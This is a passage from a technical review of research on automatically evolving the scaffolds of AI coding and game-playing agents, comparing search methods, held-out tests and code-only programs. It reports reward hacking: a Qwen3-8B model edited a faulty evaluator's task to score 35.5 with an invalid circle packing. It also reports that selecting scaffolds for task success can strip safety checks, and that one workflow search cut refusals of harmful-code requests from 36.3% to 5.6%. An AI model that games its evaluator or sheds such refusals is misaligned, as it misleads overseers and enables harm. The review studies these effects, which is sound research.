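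Lin, Liu and colleagues ran the finished scaffold on SWE-bench Verified without further changes. It solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, two more tasks than the starting scaffold (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens. They also ran it with three models from other developers, where it gained 5.1 to 10.1 points. The tests with those models reused the original 89 tasks, so a lesson fitted to one of those tasks could also help the new models.

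### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang and colleagues compared this search method with simpler uses of the same budget in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026). They gave each of four methods a budget of five on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks.

Parallel sampling, the retry experiment described earlier, makes five independent attempts with the starting scaffold. Sequential refinement also keeps the scaffold fixed, but each new attempt begins with a summary of the last one. Scaffold evolution runs every task once with the current scaffold, edits that shared scaffold, and repeats this for five rounds. The fourth method, which Wang and colleagues call harness scaling, gives each task its own copy of the scaffold and revises that copy after every attempt.

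The comparison used Agentic Harness Engineering for scaffold evolution, with one component switched off because it could look up outside material about how to build such agents. Each task ran once per round, while the original method ran it at least twice. The budget doesn't include writing the edits, which slightly favours the two methods that change the scaffold.

They measured pass@1, the share of tasks solved when the agent submits one answer, and pass@5, the share solved in at least one of five attempts. The methods could see the benchmark's test results in one condition, while the model had to judge its own work in the other. The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The starting scaffold's two scores differ because they come from separate runs.

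| Method | Pass@1 without tests | Pass@1 with tests | Pass@5 with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, evolution did slightly worse than leaving the scaffold alone. The drop was largest with GPT-5.4, whose score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's assessment of its own attempts is too noisy to guide repeated edits, because an early error affects every later round. Parallel sampling uses that assessment only once, to pick an answer, and it improved the scores of all three models.

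When tests are available, parallel sampling leads evolution by 12 points in pass@1, but this gap exaggerates the weakness of the evolved scaffolds. Parallel sampling uses the tests to choose its answer, so its pass@1 equals its pass@5, while an evolved scaffold gets one attempt without this selection. Pass@5 is a fairer comparison, and by that measure evolution trails parallel sampling by 3 points and sequential refinement by 8. The evolved scaffold's own contribution is better measured by its gain in pass@1 over the starting scaffold, which was about 2 points on the tasks that guided the search.

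When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten for Claude Opus 4.6, evolution's pass@1 with tests rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%. Harness scaling scored highest at 90.5%, followed by sequential refinement at 89.6% and parallel sampling at 88.7%, but the researchers regard these differences as within the variation between runs.

This comparison spreads the whole cost of the search over only 89 tasks, which is unfair to evolution if the improvement carries over to new tasks. A finished scaffold might then serve thousands of later tasks with one attempt each, whereas parallel sampling needs five attempts at every task and needs tests to work well.

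### Held-out tasks

Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 of the benchmark's tasks, used another 10 to choose which scaffolds to keep, and used the remaining 34 only for a final test. The average success rate on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A budget of ten made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6.

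The test used only ten tasks for selection, so a single task changes a candidate's score by ten points. With only 34 final tasks, it could easily miss a true gain of two or three points, but its results make a gain as large as seven unlikely.

The designer made sensible edits, instructing the agent to produce its required files early, copy fragile data before changing it, and check that nothing was missing before it stopped. Wang and colleagues argue that a capable agent can usually work out such steps within a single run, so storing them mostly saves time. The tasks the agent failed needed specialised reasoning that no edit supplied. In harness scaling, many edits only recorded the solution to one task, such as the exact version of a proof assistant to install or the way to count words in a particular dataset.

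Other held-out results are more favourable. Xu found gains of about five points with two models. These are unlikely to be luck, since three independent searches with GPT-5.6 Sol produced scaffolds that averaged 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2. The starting point may explain much of the difference from Wang and colleagues' result, because Xu's search began with a 49-line scaffold that had basic faults to repair. The search also used 300 training tasks from five benchmarks, rather than 45 from one.

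Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, made held-out improvement the subject of a benchmark. A designer receives a simple scaffold and may run it over the development tasks four times and over the validation tasks four times. It sees full records for the development tasks but only a total score for the validation tasks. It then nominates one scaffold, which a separate server runs on hidden test tasks. If the starting scaffold succeeds at a rate *s*₀ and the nominated one at a rate *s*, the designer's score is

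$$g = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the designer achieved. For example, if the starting scaffold solves half the tasks, a score of 0.29 means the new scaffold solves 64.5%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 0.29 on Terminal-Bench, the best result there, and 0.63 on OfficeQA, a set of research questions over a fixed collection of documents. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.14 on OfficeQA and 0.04 on Terminal-Bench, the latter too small to distinguish from noise. Evolution can therefore produce a scaffold that works better on new Terminal-Bench tasks, at least with a strong designer and a plain starting point. Ursekar and colleagues also found that designers rarely inspected individual failures in detail, and that those that did achieved no larger gains. This seems at odds with the Meta-Harness experiment, in which access to the full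 records made a large difference.

Neither Xu nor Ursekar and colleagues compared their evolved scaffolds with repeated sampling at the same cost. Their results show that search can improve a bare scaffold, but not that search is the best use of the money.

Improvements seem to transfer better to new tasks that closely resemble the tasks used to make them. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 spent four rounds adjusting Claude Code for another model on three tasks about optimizing computer systems. The gains were largest on those three tasks, were smaller on other tasks of the same type, and did not clearly extend to other types. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that search helped more on long tasks with many steps than on programming exercises that the agent could already solve nearly every time.

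Held-out testing has become more common since the spring of 2026. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for its search and reserves the other 450 for the test. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which looks for scaffolds that use fewer tokens, also keeps its final test separate from development. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that researchers use the test set exactly once. It also proposes rating each search method under a fixed budget, which limits the number of complete searches. The user keeps the scaffold that looked best before the final test, and the method's rating is the improvement that this procedure achieves even when it is unlucky.

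### Revising the scaffold during a game

Wang and colleagues suspected that a scaffold can add little on Terminal-Bench, since a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. They therefore tried games, where the agent has to learn unfamiliar rules and gets frequent feedback. They started with the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which show the agent a grid of coloured cells.

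The score for each level depends on how many actions a human and the agent need:

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more toward the total score.

All versions started from VISTA, an existing scaffold for visual games, and could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The first kept the scaffold fixed. The second could write notes to itself about the game, as VISTA normally does. The third could also create new tools, written procedures called skills, and rules triggered by particular events.

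| Version of VISTA | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaffold | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Can revise its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Can revise the whole scaffold | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The tools seem to account for much of the last step. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and ran them 197 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to compare small symbols but misjudged their size. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions, mostly by trying combinations. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols cell by cell, and it won the game in 256 actions.

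The versions had the same limit on game actions, but they probably used different amounts of computation. The benchmark did not count thinking, writing tools or running them toward that limit, and the full version used its scaffold far more. A second experiment, on five games and simulations from EdgeBench, had a stricter limit of 12 hours for each agent, including the time spent revising its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 54.7 with revision and 48.3 without it, and GPT-5.4 averaged 49.8 and 45.9. These gains are smaller, but the starting scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, which were already the product of years of engineering or were built for the models they ran.

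All of these gains came from the agent changing its scaffold while playing a game, for use in that same game. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the changed scaffold would help in another game. A tool that compares the symbols in one puzzle is closer to part of a solution than to a reusable agent. The experiments show that a model can benefit from building its own scaffolding as it works, but they leave open whether a search beforehand can build that scaffolding for it.

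The scores also reflect the choice of models. Wang and colleagues picked ones that could make progress without finishing everything, so that differences would remain visible. They note that VISTA's developers report a perfect score on all 25 public games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0.

### Writing an edit and making use of it

An edit can fail because the designer wrote it badly or because the model inside the scaffold didn't use it properly. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated these causes by pairing different models in the two roles. The designer could change stored skills, and on one benchmark also prompts and memories, but not the tools or control logic. The agent attempted each task before the designer saw the record of that attempt, so an edit could only help with later tasks.

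The choice of designer made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, the best and worst designers were at most 3.1 points apart, and the ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, the two models wrote essentially the same instructions, and each version corrected the same omission by the agent.

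The choice of agent mattered more. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, including the share of failures removed, which is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model inside the scaffold | Success before (%) | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 7% |
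| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 | 10% |

Mid-ability models gained the most. The weakest model often failed to open the skills. On SkillsBench, a benchmark for these stored procedures, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs and followed it in only 14% of those runs, compared with 96% and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Lin, Wu and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a lack of room for improvement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 also removed a smaller share of its remaining failures than the mid-ability models did.

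The pattern is less regular on SkillsBench, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1 points and the weakest and strongest models each gained 5.8. For each model, the reported gain is also the best from three designers, so the selection again favors lucky results.

The finding about designers seems to conflict with the wide differences between them in HarnessOpt-Bench, but differences in the tasks they were given may explain this. A small model may be able to write down a useful procedure after a failure, but rewriting a whole program, using a limited number of tests well and choosing which version to submit probably require a more capable model.

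### Training the weights as well

The methods described so far keep the model frozen. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* presents Self-HPO, a method that alternates between changing the scaffold and changing the model. The model first proposes edits to its scaffold and keeps the best. It then trains inside the new scaffold by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to make successful runs more likely. It bases the next round of edits on the tasks it never solved during training.

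The experiment used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 2,484 training tasks, none of them from the three benchmarks in the final test. Over those benchmarks, the original agent averaged 57.8%. Changing only the scaffold raised this to 60.1%, changing only the weights raised it to 61.9%, and changing both raised it to 64.8%. The clearest evidence about who deserves the credit comes from mixing the old and new parts on SWE-bench Verified:

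| | Original weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| Evolved scaffold | 64.5% | 69.5% |

The evolved scaffold adds 3.5 points with the original weights and 5.1 with the trained ones. Training the weights adds 3.4 points with the original scaffold and 5.0 with the evolved one. Each accounts for about half of the total gain. Together they add 1.6 points more than the sum of their separate gains, but scores varied by about a point between runs, so this extra may be noise.

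With eight attempts per task, the original agent solved 80.0% of the tasks at least once and the final agent solved 84.8%, so more attempts do not explain the whole improvement either. The difference is smaller than with a single attempt, which suggests that part of the gain came from solving tasks more reliably and part from solving new ones.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. Its designer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides after each round whether to edit the scaffold or train the weights of GPT-OSS-120B. On a test of matching descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges, scaffold edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training raised it further to 70.1%. On another task, a GPU program's running time fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds once training began.

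These figures give little evidence of how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from training. Training always began after scaffold edits had stopped helping, and no version trained the weights alone. In the legal task, the training runs were scored on the test cases, so the final accuracy is not a held-out result. In a third task, cleaning up data on gene activity, the decisive discovery after training was two lines of code that rounded the results to non-negative whole numbers. A scaffold could easily have contained those lines, although the search had not found them. This counts against Hebbar and colleagues' conclusion that training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold could supply.

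Hebbar and colleagues also warn that the scaffold and the weights are now both optimized against the same evaluator. The scaffold can adapt to quirks of the evaluator that the current weights exploit, and the weights can then train on runs that this scaffold produced. The pair may score well together but fail when either part changes.

In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a model exploit a faulty evaluator. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve problems and to edit its scaffold, which in some tasks included the evaluator. When the task was to pack circles into a square, the initial evaluator did not check whether circles overlapped or lay outside the square. The model soon reached a score of 35.5 with an arrangement that was worth nothing under the true rules.

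A second evaluator, which the model could not edit, exposed the mismatch. The system accepted a repair only if it brought the two evaluators closer to agreement. After two repairs, the model reached 2.636, matching AlphaEvolve's result. In a similar geometric problem, a version with frozen weights stopped improving after the repair, while the version that continued training kept improving. In a text-classification task from the Meta-Harness study, the trained 8-billion-weight model matched GPT-OSS-120B in a scaffold designed by Claude Code. Training can evidently make up for a model's much smaller size on a narrow task.

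### Whether scaffolds fade

If training can replace some of what a scaffold does, better models may eventually need less scaffolding. Several results in this section fit that view. The strongest models gained little from new skills on SWE-bench Verified, and the scaffold from Agentic Harness Engineering helped weaker models more than it helped GPT-5.4 at other settings. With a newer model, VISTA needed only its notes to reach a perfect score. Xu argues that fixed component structures, and separate agents that summarise records for the designer, mainly compensate for current models' weaknesses and may become unnecessary.

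In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from patching an agent's scaffold before and after training the agent. They first trained a 9-billion-weight model to write patches for the scaffold of a separate, frozen agent, rewarding it according to the change in the agent's success rate. Across three benchmarks, the patches raised that rate from 44.3% to 53.6%. They then trained the agent itself on the tasks, which brought it to 59.2% without patches, and patches from a newly trained model raised that to 64.2%. Training the agent therefore roughly halved the benefit of the patches. Each patch was written in response to failures on a batch of tasks and tested on the same batch, so part of both gains from patching may be specific to those tasks.

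The scaffold's gains may not fade as models improve, because some of the work has to happen outside the model. Better training can improve a model's decisions about when to run a command, consult stored notes or divide a job among several copies, but the tools, stored memory and parallel processes remain outside the weights. In Agentic Harness Engineering, the evolved tools and memory helped on their own, while the evolved instructions did not. In ARC-AGI-3, being able to write tools helped both models more than being able to write notes, though only slightly more for Claude Opus 4.8. The recent ELITE experiment raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by nearly 12 points, so large gains are still possible with a strong model.

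Much of this disagreement disappears if we consider a scaffold's instructions separately from its code. Once a model checks its work unprompted, a prompt telling it to do so is no longer useful, but a program that stops a command after ten minutes remains useful however good the model becomes. Xu also expects capable models to build and maintain their own scaffolds, so the forecast is more about who writes the scaffold than whether one exists.

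Adding parts to a scaffold can also lower performance. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more and more tools, skills or specialist helper agents, while keeping everything needed for the earlier tasks available. Performance on those tasks still fell, by 12.1% as tools accumulated, 13.8% with skills and 46.4% with helper agents. The models had not changed, but they had to find the right part among many irrelevant ones.

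## When the finished program can do without the model

On some tasks, the search can return a program that handles every input without calling a language model, although a language model wrote its code. The same search engine can also return programs that call a model at run time. Which kind it returns depends largely on the task and on what the user lets the program call.

### The engine behind ShinkaEvolve

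Lange and colleagues designed ShinkaEvolve, which produced both the seven-call mathematics scaffold and the circle-packing program, to need far fewer samples than AlphaEvolve. Most of its parts are meant to avoid wasted evaluations.

Like FunSearch, the engine divides its archive into islands that evolve separately. Programs can occasionally move between islands, but the best program on each island stays where it is, which keeps the islands different. To create a candidate, the engine picks a random island and a parent from it. It also puts a few other archived programs into the prompt, some chosen for their high scores and some at random.

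The engine weights possible parents with the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, which favours high scorers with few offspring. It replaces the formula's fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the median score, so that the formula works on any scale. For example, if two circle packings with equally many offspring score 2.0 and 2.6 and the median is 2.3, the better one gets about 20 times the weight of the other. With a midpoint of 0.5, their weights would be almost identical.

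The designer model edits part of the parent, rewrites it completely or combines it with another program. Before running the result, the engine checks that it is new. An embedding model turns the code into a list of numbers, and similar programs get similar lists. The engine compares this list with those of the other programs on the island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the program differs in any way that matters. The engine discards near-copies without evaluating them.

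Several language models can serve as designer, and the engine learns which to use. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player must balance the machines that have paid well against those hardly tried. A model's reward for one edit is

$$e^{\max(r - r_b,\, 0)} - 1$$

where *r* is the new program's score and *r*_b is the higher of the scores of its parent and the initial program. An edit that makes the program worse earns zero, the same as one that changes nothing, so models lose little by taking risks. The exponential also favours large improvements. Before rescaling, one improvement of 1.0 earns 1.72, while ten improvements of 0.1 earn 1.05 in total.

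Lange and colleagues tested these parts on circle packing. Always editing the best program gave quick early gains and then stalled, while the weighted choice kept producing better programs. The novelty filter also helped a lot, mostly through its similarity check, and the language model's extra judgement added little. Learning which designer to use gave a smaller gain over picking one at random.

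### Packing 26 circles

ShinkaEvolve packed 26 circles into a unit square in 150 generations, with radii summing to 2.63598, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's published result.

The evaluator in this run allowed errors of up to one millionth. Lange and colleagues made the packing exactly valid by shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth, which hardly changed the total. A separate run with exact checking also reached 2.63598, but needed more samples. The tolerance was therefore useful, because the errors it let through were easy to repair.

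The winning program starts by placing four circles near the corners, four near the middles of the sides and one in the centre. It arranges the other 17 in two rings around the centre, using the angle found in sunflower heads. It then adjusts all 26 radii and 52 coordinates together with SLSQP, a standard numerical method that uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the total. The solution must satisfy 104 conditions that keep the circles inside the square and 325 that keep each pair from overlapping.

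A gradient method usually stops at the nearest arrangement that no small change improves. The program therefore adds simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. In each of 250 rounds, it moves a few circles or rotates a ring and runs the gradient method again. It always accepts a better packing, and accepts one that is worse by *d* with probability

$$e^{-d/T}$$

The temperature *T* starts at 0.05, where the program has an 82% chance of accepting a loss of 0.01. Without reheating, that chance falls to about 50% by the last round. The program reheats, raising the temperature again, if it goes more than 62 rounds without a new record. A final gradient run refines the best packing found.

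All of this uses ordinary numerical libraries. The function that the search could rewrite takes no input, and the surrounding code gives it no way to query a model. In the mathematics task, by contrast, the surrounding code passed a model-calling function to every candidate. The two runs also had different settings; for example, the mathematics run used four islands instead of two and did not learn which designer to prefer. But these settings affect how the search proposes and selects code, not whether the code can call a model.

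The same engine has produced other programs that don't call a model. On ten programming contest problems, it improved existing C++ programs by about 2.3% on average. It also found a new term for a formula used to train language models. The formula is ordinary arithmetic, although Lange and colleagues had to train a small language model to score each version.

### Code, prompts and agents from one engine

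*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent engine that treats every task as improving a piece of text. The text can be a program, a prompt or a complete agent, which makes the choice of product explicit. The user supplies an evaluator and usually a starting text. Besides a score, the evaluator can return error messages, measurements or a picture of the result, which the designer reads before proposing a change. The engine keeps any candidate that is best on at least one task or measure, even if its average is poor.

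| Task | Finished product | Calls a language model when used? | Result | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Program | No | 2.63598 | $6 |
| Sending data between cloud providers | Routing program | No | 40.2% cheaper than shortest-path routing | $52, including a second scheduling task |
| Operations on graphics processors | 31 small programs | No | 87% match or beat the standard library's speed | $140 |
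| AIME 2025 | Prompt | Yes | Accuracy rises from 46.7% to 60.0% | $6 |
| ARC grid puzzles | Agent | Yes | Accuracy rises from 32.5% to 89.5% | $145 |

The engine evolved a prompt that told a model how to write programs for the graphics processors. These programs contain no model calls, so the text a search evolves need not be what the user runs.

The ARC agent grew from ten lines with one call to Gemini 3 Flash into more than 300 lines. It asks the model to infer a puzzle's rule and write code that applies it, then runs the code on the examples. If the code fails, the model tries up to twice to repair it, and if that fails too, the model predicts the answer directly. Because each puzzle has a different rule, the model writes a new plain program for each one at run time. The search cost $144.70, of which $144 went to model calls made by the candidate agents and 70 cents to proposing the changes.

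Although the engine handles many kinds of text, it did better at circle packing than OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Agrawal and colleagues ran both with GPT-5.1 as the designer. Their engine reached a score of 2.63598 after 63 evaluations, while OpenEvolve had reached 2.6307 after 200.

A finished program that doesn't use a language model can still contain a neural network. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used self-editing agents, similar to hyperagents, to design programs that minimize mathematical functions. In the finished optimizer, a small trained network adjusts the search as it runs. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was used only for the design. On held-out functions, the optimizer closed an average of 96.7% of the gap between its starting value and the best possible value, compared with 89.4% for the strongest earlier method.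 An engineer can read its code, but its decisions also depend on trained weights, so it is harder to predict than the circle-packing program.

### Dividing a game between code and a model

Games allow a more direct comparison, because either a model or a program can choose the moves. Language models often lose by breaking the rules. In a chess competition on the Kaggle platform, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write code to prevent illegal moves.

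The Google DeepMind researchers describe three ways to divide the work between the code and the model. When the code acts as a filter, it generates a set of legal moves and the model ranks them. When it acts as a verifier, the model proposes a move and the code checks it. If the move is illegal, the scaffold calls the model again with a warning in the prompt. When the code acts as a policy, it chooses the move without calling the model. The experiments cover the verifier and the policy.

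For each game, the search develops two functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. It arranges earlier versions in a tree and picks which to revise using Thompson sampling, the same kind of random draw that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to pick agents. For the verifier, a version's value is the share of its moves that are legal. The code plays in ten copies of the game until it makes an illegal move, crashes or reaches 1,000 steps.

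The model then receives up to five failures with their error messages. If the judging function accepted an illegal move, the model revises both functions, but if the judging function correctly rejected the move, only the proposing function needs repair. The search continues until every move is legal or time runs out.

Lou and colleagues used TextArena, a collection of text-based games. They excluded nine games whose moves are free text, such as Mafia and Codenames, which left 145 games for one or two players. Many of these are variants, including 13 versions of one dice game. To make the task harder, they removed lists of legal moves from the game descriptions, so the rules had to be inferred from the code's failures. Some games needed only one revision, but chess needed 64.

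Every move was legal in new test runs of the 145 games, with ten runs of 1,000 steps per game. But when a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposed the moves and the verifier checked them, it still made some illegal moves in seven of 16 one-player games. Its lowest rate of legal moves was 96.6%, on a sliding-tile puzzle, up from 84.7% without the verifier. The illegal moves probably got through because the model proposes kinds of moves that the code never proposed, so the search had not tested the verifier on them.

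The verifier nevertheless made the model a much stronger player. Over 16 two-player games with 40 matches each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its verifier won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%, with the rest drawn. It won 64.8% against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a verifier. The second comparison shows the effect of the code more clearly because both sides used the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no verifier, so its losses do not show that the smaller model had become better at strategy.

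### Playing without the model

For the policy, Lou and colleagues also rewarded good play. A version scored zero if it made an illegal move, and otherwise

$$H = 0.5 + 0.5r$$

where *r* is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. The search ran for up to 256 iterations per game, with an average of 89. The finished policies use only standard Python and numerical libraries.

| Player | Mean reward over 16 one-player games |
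|---|---|
| Code alone | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |

The code's lead over GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning is small and uneven. Both had perfect scores on eight games. GPT-5.2 did better on five others and the code on three, but the code won two of those three by large margins. On a peg-jumping puzzle, the code scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429. On a game about finding the option with the highest reward, the code scored 0.459 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.000. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times with extended reasoning, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change which one leads.

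The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash is more striking because that model wrote the code. On Minesweeper, the model scored 0.637 when it chose the moves itself, while its code scored 0.940. The player must open every safe cell on a grid, and each opened cell shows how many of its neighbours contain mines. If a cell shows 2 and has exactly two unopened neighbours, the code marks both as mines. Once it has found all the mines around a number, it marks the remaining neighbours as safe. It also compares overlapping groups of cells. When nothing is certain, it estimates each cell's risk and opens the least risky one.

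The model has probably learned these rules too, but it has to apply them correctly at every move. In a program, the rules have to be coded correctly only once, and the search can test the code over many games. But the program may depend on details of the game it was written for. The Minesweeper code assumes ten mines when it estimates the risk of a cell with no numbers nearby, so the estimate would be wrong on a board with more or fewer mines.

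The finished policies cost almost nothing to run, while the two sets of GPT-5.2 matches cost about $640 in total, or roughly $2.70 for each of the 240 matches. This comparison leaves out the cost of the search, but the search happens only once for each game, so its cost per match falls as the program plays more.

### Games against an opponent

Lou and colleagues did not test code-only play on two-player games. A good move in these games depends on what the opponent will do next, so strong programs often explore possible continuations before each move. To do this, the code needs a simulator that can work out the position after any sequence of moves. The researchers consider such a simulator difficult to learn from text games.

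With a simulator, however, a program can play two-player games without calling a language model. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to develop tree-search programs in C++. One part of each program selects which continuations to explore and is the same for every game. Another part contains knowledge of a particular game, such as how to estimate whether a position is good. AlphaEvolve evolved the general part on 50 games, including board games, poker and games with more than two players.

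They then tested the general part with 50 milliseconds for each decision. Across five independent searches, it ranked above a standard AlphaZero-style tree search in an average of 62% of the 19 games those searches had not used. On 360 artificially generated games, the figure was 70%. The system has to create game-specific code from the rules of each new game, but it can do this before play begins.

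The evolved programs remain much weaker than dedicated game engines. They lost nearly every game against engines set to medium or high difficulty. Against the easiest settings, they scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board, but 32% to 41% in Othello. Li and colleagues conclude that search can improve a program's existing knowledge of a game but can't replace missing knowledge.

Smaller projects also produce plain code for multiplayer games. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) stores a Python policy once the policy wins more than 60% of its games against earlier ones. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a frozen model writes Python policies for situations where individual and shared interests conflict, and every player runs the same policy. The lack of two-player results for AutoHarness's policies therefore reflects the difficulty of its setup and does not show that playing against an opponent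 requires a language model.

### What decides whether a model call survives

Together, these experiments suggest that whether a search removes the model depends on whether the program can call one, whether rules can handle the program's inputs, and whether calls reduce its score. This is an inference from a small number of cases, and none of the experiments tested it directly.

The clearest reason for a finished program to run without a model is that researchers ruled out model calls before the search began. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing program received no function for querying a model, so its lack of model calls isn't evidence that the search would have avoided them. The same applies to AutoHarness's policies. Lou and colleagues note that such code could in principle call a language model, but they restricted it to ordinary Python.

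Even if a program can call a language model, whether it needs to depends partly on its inputs. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a self-editing agent that could use a model but did not have to. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. The agent first tried to improve a method that called the model. After six failed attempts, it replaced that method with an ordinary search algorithm and reached 100% accuracy.

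A program can solve this game because there are few possibilities. Four numbers can be put in at most 24 orders, with 64 ways to choose the three operations and five ways to place the brackets, so the program has to check at most 7,680 expressions. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, but checking them requires understanding a problem written in English. The free-text games that Lou and colleagues excluded are even harder, because a short list of rules can't capture the possible moves or their meaning.

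The effect of cost is easiest to see with a simple score. Suppose that the evaluator subtracts λ percentage points from a program's accuracy *a* for each of its *c* model calls:

$$S = a - \lambda c$$

On the AIME problems used in its search, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold scored 34.4% with seven calls, and a single call scored 18.4%. When an evaluator deducts points for each call, the scaffold beats the single call only if the deduction is less than about 2.7 points per call. A program that makes no calls and solves nothing would beat both only if the deduction were more than 18.4 points. In the one-player games, the code alone scored higher than the model with its verifier, so an evaluator would choose the code even with no deduction.

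Evaluators that ignore cost may lead a search to rely more on the model. When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on their agent, it began calling stronger models such as GPT-4o on some tasks. Its score on school mathematics rose to 90.6%, from 64.2% when it had to use GPT-3.5. No experiment here varied only the price of a call, so the size of any effect from ignoring cost is unknown.

Even under favourable conditions, the search has to find a program that works. In several other runs on the Game of 24, which can be solved completely without a model, Yin and colleagues' agent never dropped its model calls. It improved them instead, by checking answers with code and trying again after failures.

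## What selection leaves unchecked and how a scaffold can be bounded

A search keeps the scaffolds that score well, and the score covers only what the evaluator measures. If two candidates solve the same number of programming problems and only one of them refuses to write malicious software, the search ranks them equally. Hu and colleagues scored their agents on performance alone and left cost, speed and robustness to future work. Most later searches also used a single measure of task success.

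What happens to an unscored property depends on how it relates to the score. Let ρ be the correlation between the two across candidates, and σ the standard deviation of the unscored property. If the relation is roughly linear, choosing a candidate whose score is *k* standard deviations above average changes the unscored property by an average of

$$\Delta = \rho\,k\,\sigma$$

For the best of ten candidates, *k* is about 1.54, as in the earlier Terminal-Bench example. If the candidates' refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of −0.5 with the score, choosing the best one lowers the refusal rate by about 8 points. The refusal rate rises as a side benefit if the correlation is positive, and it can drift either way if there is no correlation, because the search doesn't reject changes that lower it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats selection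 as a possible cause of unsafe changes, but does not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, expect the correlation to be negative for many safety measures. A tool that checks inputs, filters outputs or asks for permission takes time and sometimes blocks a step that would have earned points, so a search that rewards speed and task success will tend to drop it, even if nobody is attacking the system. The researchers divide the possible weak points of these systems into 25 categories and rate 17 of them as critical, based on judgement rather than measurement. They also expect evolving agents to gain tools and almost never lose them. This is less certain, because Ke, Patil and colleagues found that extra tools can lower performance, so a search might remove some.

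### Refusals after a workflow search

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how a search affected refusals. They ran AFlow, the tree search over workflows, for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The search started from a workflow that makes one call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They then tested the first workflow and the best evolved one, both using the same frozen model, on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

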